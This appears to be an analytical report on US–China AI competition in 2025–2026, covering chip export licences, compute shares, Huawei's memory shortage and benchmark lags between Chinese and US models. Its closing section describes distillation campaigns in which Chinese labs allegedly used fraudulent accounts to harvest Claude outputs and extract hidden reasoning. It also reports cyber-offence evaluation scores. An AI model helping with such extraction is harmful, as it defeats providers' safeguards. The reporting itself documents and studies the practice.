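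Epoch's other count, from October 2026, tracks chips through customs records. This works because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins the processor to its memory. This count gave the shares of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, including the chips China makes itself. China's share by number of chips was higher, about 18%, because it relies on weaker chips. The US share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the data.

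The two counts agree fairly well. Adding smuggled chips to the ownership count gives China 8% to 10% of the world's total.

Both figures could be too low for China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in the country. Epoch estimates that a data centre uses about twice as much power as its chips alone. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers whole data centres full of H100s, which draw 700 watts each, it would power about 1.1 million chips. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the total in H100-equivalents would be higher. Nanos and colleagues' estimate runs into 2026 and Epoch's stops at the end of 2025, so the two don't necessarily conflict. Nanos and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can't check most of it.

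### The licensed chips in H100-equivalents

To put the licensed sales in proportion, we need a figure for what the United States adds in a year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If 78% of them go to the United States, that is

23 million × 0.78 ≈ 18 million.

This is probably low, because it leaves out chips from Google, Amazon and AMD. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. One quarter's output of one company's chip was about as large as China's entire stock nine months earlier. The same page puts the growth of world computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. Applied to the 20 million at the end of 2025, that growth rate gives US additions of

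20 million × (2.6 − 1) × 0.78 ≈ 25 million.

The table uses the lower figure of 18 million, which slightly overstates the importance of the licensed chips. For China it uses a stock of 2 million.

| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents | Share of China's stock at the end of 2025 | Share of US additions in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20s sold under licence | about 4,000 | 600 | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| H200s delivered to the mainland | 35,000–80,000 | 35,000–80,000 | 2–4% | 0.2–0.4% |
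| H200s reportedly in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 600,000 | 30% | 3% |

The United States adds 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or about 49,000 a day. At that rate, it takes 18 minutes to add as much computing power as the licensed H20s provide, between 17 and 39 hours to match the delivered H200s, and 12 days to match the Hong Kong stockpile.

Measured by memory bandwidth, each H20 equals 1.2 H100s, but even then 4,000 of them would count as only 4,800.

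The 600,000 Hong Kong chips are the only large entry in the table. If they are there and Beijing lets them in, they would increase China's stock by between a fifth and a half, depending on which estimate of the stock is right. They would barely reduce the American lead, which is far larger, but they could matter a good deal to a few Chinese laboratories that are short of training chips.

### What forecasters expected

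While Washington was debating the sales, the most detailed forecasts came from the Institute for Progress (IFP), which compared how much AI computing power each country would get from chips made in 2026. Its ratios therefore describe one year's additions, and total stocks of computing power would have changed more slowly.

| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage over China |
|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling (analysis of Hopper sales) | 21 to 49 times |
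| Unrestricted H200 exports | 6.7 to 1.2 times |
| No exports and no smuggling (analysis of Blackwell sales) | 31 times |
| B30A exports | Less than 4 times |
| B30A and comparable chips from all US companies, most aggressive case | China ahead by 1.1 times |

The ranges in the Hopper analysis are wide partly because the Institute for Progress did not know how much developers would use Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic. If developers use it heavily, each Blackwell chip counts as more computing power, and the American lead is larger because the United States has most of these chips. The low end of the export scenario also assumes very high Chinese demand.

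The B30A was a weakened Blackwell chip that Nvidia hoped to sell to China. The Institute for Progress estimated that a B30A training cluster would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same total performance, a difference that Chinese state subsidies could easily cover. Blackwell chips remained under the presumption of denial, so the estimate was never tested.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the number of H200-class chips mattered most, and that a few hundred thousand would have a very different effect from several million. It cited an IFP estimate that China would buy more than 2 million in a year without sales restrictions.

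We can redo IFP's comparison with later figures. Epoch expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. Counting Huawei as China's only domestic supplier and taking 60,000 as the number of H200s delivered, the US advantage in new computing power is

- 18 ÷ 0.88 ≈ 20 times with no H200s at all;
- 18 ÷ (0.88 + 0.06) ≈ 19 times with the H200s that arrived;
- 18 ÷ (0.88 + 0.88) ≈ 10 times if China had received all 879,000 chips that BIS approved by May, and all were as fast as the H200;
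- 18 ÷ (0.88 + 2) ≈ 6 times with the 2 million that IFP thought China would buy.

The first and last results are close to IFP's own numbers at 8-bit precision, so its arithmetic is sound. But China did not import chips on the scale that IFP's export scenarios assumed, because Washington capped the sales and Beijing then blocked most of those still allowed.

Smuggling increased China's total computing power more than licensed sales did. If smugglers brought in as much in 2026 as Epoch estimates they did in 2025, the American advantage in computing power is about 13 times rather than 19.

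### The RTX Pro 5500 orders

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, which needed no US licence. They ordered more than 3 million, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Each card has 84 gigabytes of GDDR7, a type of graphics memory, and as many processing cores as Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026). The RTX Pro 5500 costs about $11,400.

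A chip that scores 4,800 or more in total processing performance needs a licence, so a card sold without one has at most 4,800 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 0.3 of an H100's performance. Three million such cards would equal at most about 900,000 H100s, more than ten times the number of H200s delivered.

China won't get close to 3 million cards soon. Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. A later Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, gives a figure of only 1%. It puts the whole Chinese order at about twice the three companies' share, or 6 million cards at the sticker price.

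| Share of the $70 billion order that Nvidia fills | Cards | H100-equivalents, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61,000 | 18,000 |
| 5% | 310,000 | 90,000 |
| 10% | 610,000 | 190,000 |

Even 5% would probably bring in more computing power than the licensed H200s did. The orders may overstate demand, because buyers who expect to receive a tenth of what they order have good reason to order more than they need. It is also unclear whether Beijing would let these cards in, since it told companies to cancel orders for a similar card in 2025.

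### Do sales keep China dependent on Nvidia?

Nvidia and David Sacks, the Trump adviser, defended chip sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology and slow Huawei down. Most AI developers write programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on its chips. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its programs for Huawei's equivalent, CANN. Huawei then earns less to spend on research and gets fewer fault reports from demanding customers, so its products improve more slowly.

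Huawei's recent progress was a major reason the White House approved H200 exports, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*. Officials considered options ranging from exporting no AI chips to flooding the market to "overwhelm" Huawei. They judged Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 comparable to Nvidia's best system at the time, but it links 384 Ascend 910C chips, while Nvidia's Blackwell system has 72 processors. Needing about five times as many chips makes it hard for Huawei to compete if it can't make enough of them.

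### Huawei's output and the memory shortage

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips that are about seven times as fast on average. Huawei's chips would therefore have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. The highest figure in Epoch's range is 6%.

Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed right beside the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of the year's production shows how much Huawei has had to improvise:

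| Chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM. Huawei's 950 series is about a third slower than the older 910C at 8-bit arithmetic. Many of the 910C's processors reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch thinks Huawei made the 950's pieces of silicon smaller because larger ones are more likely to contain a defect.

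If Huawei had only Chinese HBM to work with, its output would look far worse. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory. The combined gap is

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times.

Epoch expects the memory gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times as Nvidia's chips improve. Together, these gaps would leave Nvidia about 100 times ahead of Huawei. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The forecast depends heavily on how fast Chinese memory factories can expand, but the gap stays above 20 times throughout Epoch's uncertainty range.

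Other Chinese designers may have better chips than Huawei's. Iluvatar CoreX reported that its Tiangai 300 beat the H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). The company's own choice of benchmarks calls for caution, and a good design doesn't solve the memory shortage. Several of Huawei's rivals compete with it for the same Chinese HBM, so any increase in their output would partly reduce Huawei's.

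### Would more Nvidia sales have slowed Huawei?

In the short term, licensed Nvidia sales probably did not displace many Huawei chips. A sale by Nvidia takes business from Huawei only if Huawei had a chip to sell instead. In September 2026, Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*), so it would have sold about the same number of chips whether or not Nvidia's H200s arrived.

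Opponents of the licensed sales mainly argue that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia and that the controls should therefore stay. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations made this case after Trump's December 2025 announcement. The Institute for Progress made a similar argument about supply, and added that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips whatever Washington did, for example by keeping American chips out of critical infrastructure. Beijing went further and kept out most of the H200s.

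H200 sales would also have eased the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that limits Huawei. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM. The 600,000 in Hong Kong contain about 85 million gigabytes, nearly three times as much as in all the Ascend 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. China would have used this memory in the H200s themselves rather than removing it.

Chinese laboratories' trouble with Huawei hardware gives Nvidia's side some support, because it shows that Chinese developers did depend on Nvidia. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also reports that Huawei's chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still ran most of its inference on Western hardware.

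But they depended on it even while Washington was restricting sales, which weakens the case that sales are needed to keep them dependent. The RTX Pro 5500 orders suggest the same, since China's largest technology companies still wanted millions of Nvidia's weaker cards after more than a year with almost no licensed Nvidia chips.

China may be becoming slightly less dependent on Nvidia chips. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. These would make up half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026 and have the computing power of about 80,000 H100s. The source is a minor news site, and the plan may not be carried out. Still, large customers like DeepSeek are how Huawei's software would improve. Epoch describes a possible cycle in which the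 shortage of Nvidia chips pushes Chinese laboratories to use Ascends, their engineers find the faults, and Huawei fixes them. Epoch thinks this cycle has only just begun and that Huawei's CANN software remains years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

China has its own version of this debate. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a "buy" camp that wants the best available foreign chips because going without them would leave Chinese AI far behind, and an opposing camp that wants to rely on Chinese chips. Beijing largely avoided the sales, which is some evidence that Chinese officials take seriously the argument that buying would make China dependent. It also means that selling chips to keep China dependent is a hard strategy to carry out, because it needs Beijing's cooperation.

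Nvidia's argument is stronger over a longer period. Once Chinese factories make enough HBM, Huawei will be limited more by the quality of its chips and software, which lost revenue and customers could hurt. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China, gives a rough idea of the stakes in *Recursive Self-Denial*, which compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese firms in 2030, including what they rent.

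| US policy | Weak growth in Chinese chip output | Strong growth in Chinese chip output |
|---|---|---|
| Looser, with Chinese firms renting from US cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tight, with strict enforcement and no H200 licences | 17 times | 5 times |

If Nvidia is entirely right that tight controls cause strong growth in Chinese output and loose ones keep it weak, then on these numbers the American lead in 2030 is 5 times under either policy. If the controls have a smaller effect on Chinese production, tight controls leave the United States further ahead. Rhodium's looser policy relies more on renting than on chip sales, so this isn't a direct test of the H200 decision. By 2030, China might also prefer a strong industry of its own to a larger amount of rented computing power.

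## Has the gap between US and Chinese AI models narrowed since 2025?

The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, but its best models are only a few months ahead. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China was about four months behind. The gap grew to about eight months by the end of that year, then shrank to two or three by November and December 2026. These figures come from different testers, and tests that developers can't prepare for tend to put Chinese models further behind, so the recent narrowing is probably smaller than it looks.

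### How to work out a lag in months

The usual measure of the gap is the time between a Chinese model and the first US model that scored as high. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this measure using the Progress Index, which keeps models from different years on one scale. The index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 337. The first US model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which by Raschka's count came out on 1 September 2026. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was

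1 September to 4 November = 64 days.

Two other end dates are just as reasonable. One is 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which gives 52 days. The other is 3 December, when K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model and Fable 5.1's score was 93 days old.

A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so release days are the low points. The previous flagship, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. Unless another Chinese model overtook it in the meantime, K3 was about six months behind on the eve of K3.1 Pro's launch, and the launch shortened the measured lag by four months.

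### Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, US companies made every model that set a record on the index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four months to 14 months. It was longest after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, because no Chinese model beat it until May 2024.

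Epoch's scores also show the gap widening in late 2025. In July, a reasoning model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series scored 145.3, about the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from late March, a lag of four months. OpenAI's o3, from April, had scored 146.8. No Chinese model passed that score in the rest of the year, so by mid-December the lag was more than eight months.

The scores are less precise than these dates suggest. Epoch AI gives that Qwen3 model a score range of 141.9 to 148.4. It estimates that the best US score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so the range covers more than five months of progress, longer than the lag in July.

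Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with US ones, since most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best US models are closed. In autumn 2025, it put the average open-weight lag at three months, or about 7 points. For the first months of 2026, it found a lag of four months, or 8 points.

The gap looks twice as long when measured in points as it does in months, because eight points also separated GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. A likely reason for the difference is that US models improve in jumps. A lag in months starts with the first US model to reach the Chinese score, even if that model went far past it. For example, the record on Epoch's index was 169 on 23 October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 174 by 11 November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart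 (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At the usual rate, those five points would have taken more than four months.

### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, gets longer lags. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results with a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that a model solves a task is

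p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, so it can compare models tested on partly different tasks. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times higher. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 solves it about 93% of the time. CAISI judged V4 to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

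DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks put V4 level with US models that were only two months old. Some of CAISI's results show how both could be true:

| Test | Access to the questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 71% | 32% |
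| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Mostly private | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 44% |

Both models score close to the maximum on the mathematics contest, so the test can't distinguish them. The large differences are on the private tests and the hacking challenges. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark or accidentally train on its questions, but they can't do either with questions they have never seen. The hacking challenges are public, though, so secrecy explains only part of the pattern, and the difficulty of the tests also matters.

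*How far behind are open models?* found a similar split across 17 benchmarks, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The gap had been smallest around the release of R1. Percentage gaps are even harder to interpret, because a few per cent can mean near-equality or a lag of most of a year, depending on how hard the tests are. In the same month that CAISI was testing V4, Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best US and Chinese models 2.7% apart (Caixin Global, 2026).

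CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, so its finding of a long lag deserves some scrutiny. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. DeepSeek also conceded in its technical report that V4 was three to six months behind, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out. The lag may be shorter than eight months, but it is clearly longer than two.

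CAISI's next result was better for China. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Cybersecurity and long tasks

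In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on CAISI's tests. The Decoder reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in this field in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. This is the clearest sign of narrowing from a single tester using the same method.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the gap on Epoch's cybersecurity index was six to seven months in October. The best open-weight model on the index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Those US models were only four or five months old at that point, so the two institutes' results are closer than they first appear.

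Kimi K3 did worse against the newest US models than a lag of 95 days might suggest. In July 2026 the British and American institutes gave it 41 tasks that involved turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best US models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

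The institutes also tested K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best US models completed it in six and seven. The research organisation METR uses a similar measure called a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. By that standard, the best US models could handle the 20-hour attack and K3 could not. However, this was only one task, and the simulated network had no defenders.

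### Rankings on release day

K3 nevertheless caused alarm in Washington and Silicon Valley. On the website Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, such as building web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought it could cut the gap to weeks. Axios's headline greatly overstates the result, because front-end coding is only one skill. In Arena's broader text ranking, the article names one US model that trailed K3, Opus 4.8, which Fable 5 had already replaced as Anthropic's flagship.

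The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, put K3 at least four months behind the US, with a median guess of six months. One reason given is that K3's benchmark results all use its maximum effort setting, which typically takes many more tokens than the US models use in similar tests.

K3.1 Pro came closer still in October. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of ten tests that includes computer work, scientific programming and expert exam questions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks it fourth of 215 models. Willison reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, while Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. The order depends heavily on the tests, since GPT-6 Astra tied with Opus 5.5 for first place on Epoch's index the same day.

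Six weeks later, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis occasionally revises this index, so some of the change may come from the scoring. But US companies had also released new flagship models in November, and the three-point gap was likely to be temporary.

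### Is there a trend?

The table lists the best available lag at each point. Raschka's figures are for the day a developer published the weights, except in the last row.

| Date | Chinese model | Tester | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Raschka | 130 days (4 months) |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 reasoning model | Calculated from Epoch's scores | 4 months |
| December 2025 | Qwen3 models | Calculated from Epoch's scores | More than 8 months |
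| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | 8 months |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 6 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Raschka | 95 days (3 months) |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days (2 months) |
| 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 93 days (3 months) |

The lag seems to halve between June and July 2026, but that is also when the table switches from CAISI's figures to Raschka's. CAISI would probably have found a lag longer than 95 days if it had measured K3's overall ability. A Mozilla report estimates that China's open-weight models are four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, and that seems about right for the second half of 2026.

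Raschka's release-day figures fall from 130 days to 95 and then 64, but there are only three of them. Epoch's open-weight average rose slightly between late 2025 and early 2026. Together, the measurements suggest the gap widened in the second half of 2025 and narrowed during 2026, but there is no clear trend across the two years.

Straight-line extrapolation has already failed once. In *Prediction*, Dborin used the lag on the Intelligence Index to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was 93 days behind.

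A month of lag also covers more progress than it used to. The best score on Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and METR's time horizon sped up later that year, according to Epoch AI. Progress may have picked up again in 2026. Gemini 3 Pro held the record in November 2025 with 154 points, and Fable 5.2 held it a year later with 174, a rise of 20 points compared with the earlier rate of 14. At those rates,

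- 130 days in early 2025 cover 14 × 130/365 ≈ 5.0 points;
- 93 days in late 2026 cover 20 × 93/365 ≈ 5.1 points.

This estimate is rough because it applies Epoch's rates to lags from a different index, but it suggests that Chinese models' time lag behind US models shrank without the gap in ability shrinking much.

Chinese models can reach parity with US models on a set of tests after the frontier has already moved. SemiAnalysis uses a different set of benchmarks for each period and sets the period's best result at 100. On the set for early chatbots, DeepSeek V3 came within 1.5 points of GPT-4o in December 2024, but OpenAI had released its first reasoning models three months earlier.

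### What the scores leave out

Raschka's comparison covers only open-weight models, so it leaves out closed Chinese ones such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. If Qwen4-Max is better than K3.1 Pro, China is less than 93 days behind. Open-weight models used to be a good stand-in for Chinese models, but this is becoming less true as Chinese companies release closed models and US companies release open-weight ones. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out in December 2026 and was 175 days behind the closed frontier, much further back than K3.1 Pro.

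Unreleased models probably matter more. All these measures count the lag from the date a US company releases a model, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 running internally two months before Fable 5.1's release, K3.1 Pro's lag at publication would be about four months instead of two. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so the correction depends on how much longer one side holds its models back than the other.

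Benchmarks are also a poor guide to ordinary work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports, with roughly the information a new employee would get. Mantell and Stewart report that the closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. The test was small, with one attempt at each task, but developers had no chance to prepare for it.

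Good scores don't guarantee that a company can serve many users. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. K3.1 Pro also needs a lot of computation per answer. It produced 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 87 million for comparable models.

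Publishing the weights eases the shortage of computing power for users, because companies elsewhere can run Kimi on their own chips. It helps less if a Chinese laboratory wants to run thousands of agents on its own research. Even if the best Chinese model were as good as the best American one, the United States has seven times the computing power and could run about seven times as many copies of an equally efficient model.

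## Did the loosened controls cause any change in the gap?

Licensed chip sales did not cause the gap to narrow in 2026, because it was already narrowing before the first sizeable H200 deliveries, and Nvidia and AMD had sold too few weaker chips under licence to matter. Withdrawing the diffusion rule may have had some effect, because Moonshot reportedly depended on Nvidia chips outside China to develop Kimi K3. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is better supported than either explanation, but nobody has shown how many months of the narrowing it accounts for.

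### What to compare with

A chip sale narrows the gap only if a developer receives the chips, installs them, trains a model on them and releases a better model than it would have without the sale. The last condition is the hardest to check, because a company that couldn't buy H200s might have smuggled them or rented them in Malaysia and trained a similar model.

The H20 licences loosened the controls relative to the April 2025 ban, but US policy on that chip was still tighter than in January 2025, when it needed no licence. Nvidia's H20 sales collapsed over the year. This net tightening probably widened the gap, if it had any effect. The H200 is a clearer case of loosening, because Chinese firms could not legally import it before.

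### Which models could licensed chips have affected?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses three months as a rough length for a training run. ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in the weeks before 19 August 2026. A model trained on them from scratch could hardly have come out before November, even if engineers had the chips running within days.

| Release | Model | Licensed chips in mainland China by then | Could they have helped? |
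|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | None | No |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 reasoning model | None | No |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 4,000 H20s and some AMD MI308s | Hardly |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The same | Hardly |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The same, plus "very few" H200s | Hardly |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 20,000 H200s at ByteDance and Tencent | Hardly |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tens of thousands of H200s at several large firms | Only if Moonshot had access to some |

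AMD's $390 million of MI308 sales would amount to about 26,000 chips if each sold at the H20's price. If the MI308 is also as fast as the H20, all of 2025's licensed chips together had the arithmetic speed of about 4,500 H100s, or 0.2% of China's stock.

The H200s could have mattered more to an individual company. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed, 10,000 of them perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴, so one company's delivery could train a model with nearly eight times as much computation. But the firms known to have received H200s by August did not make any of the models in the table. H200s are harder to rule out in the training of Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max, since Alibaba may have received some by early November.

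### Older stockpiles and chips abroad

Chinese developers already had a large supply of legal Nvidia chips. More than a million H20s went to China in 2024, according to TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher* (2025), a summary of an interview. That is about 250 times the number Nvidia sold under the later licences. A million H20s equal only 150,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, but about 1.2 million in memory bandwidth. Training a reasoning model involves generating many long answers, which suits the H20, so these chips could well have supported the Chinese reasoning models of 2025.

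The stockpile can explain how China stayed close, but not why it got closer in 2026. Chinese-made chips don't explain it either. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that, even on generous assumptions, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026. The US share of the world's new computing power rose over the same period. China as a whole did not gain on the United States in chips while its models were catching up, although a particular laboratory might have.

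Moonshot is the best candidate. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, which are Nvidia Blackwell chips, and had used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). That article's headline is firmer than its evidence, which is Kratsios's post. The Information separately reported that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that the company was also looking for more Blackwells for K4, a much larger model.

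This is the case where the 2025 loosening is most likely to have affected a leading model. Under the diffusion rule, a Thai company could have bought only about 450 B300s a year without a licence. After BIS stopped enforcing the rule, the company could buy as many as it wanted, provided it had no Chinese parent.

It is doubtful that the diffusion rule would have stopped Moonshot from training K3. Ordinary licences would have allowed Thailand about 13,000 B300s over three years, and Moonshot could also have looked for chips in other countries. The rule's limits on training for foreign customers exempted open-weight models such as K3. If Moonshot bought the servers itself, it broke a restriction that predated the rule and stayed in force after the rule was withdrawn. The withdrawal probably made overseas chips easier and cheaper to get, but the public evidence doesn't show how many Moonshot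 used or what it would have done without them.

### Better algorithms

Chinese laboratories may have made up for a shortage of chips by using them more efficiently. DeepSeek developed widely used methods for reducing the memory a model needs and for training it to reason. A shortage also gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas that could save computing power, so tighter controls might have made Chinese laboratories more efficient.

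Epoch AI doubts that this advantage is large. A new method closes a gap only if it helps the laboratory with fewer chips more than its rivals, and US companies can read DeepSeek's papers. Researchers also need chips to test whether an idea works at scale. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined, and most such spending goes to experiments.

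Copying a method is easier than inventing it, and several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first, o1. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that o1 took ten times as much training computation as R1. The ease of copying helps to explain why the gap was short in January 2025. However, a laboratory that copies still has to work out which methods matter and run its own training, so copying alone would normally leave it some months behind.

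### Distillation from US models

A developer distils a stronger model by sending it many prompts, saving the answers and training its own model to reproduce them. The answers are more useful if they include the reasoning the stronger model wrote before answering. US companies usually hide or summarise this reasoning, and much of the recent dispute is about attempts to extract it.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic reported far higher figures in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

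| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
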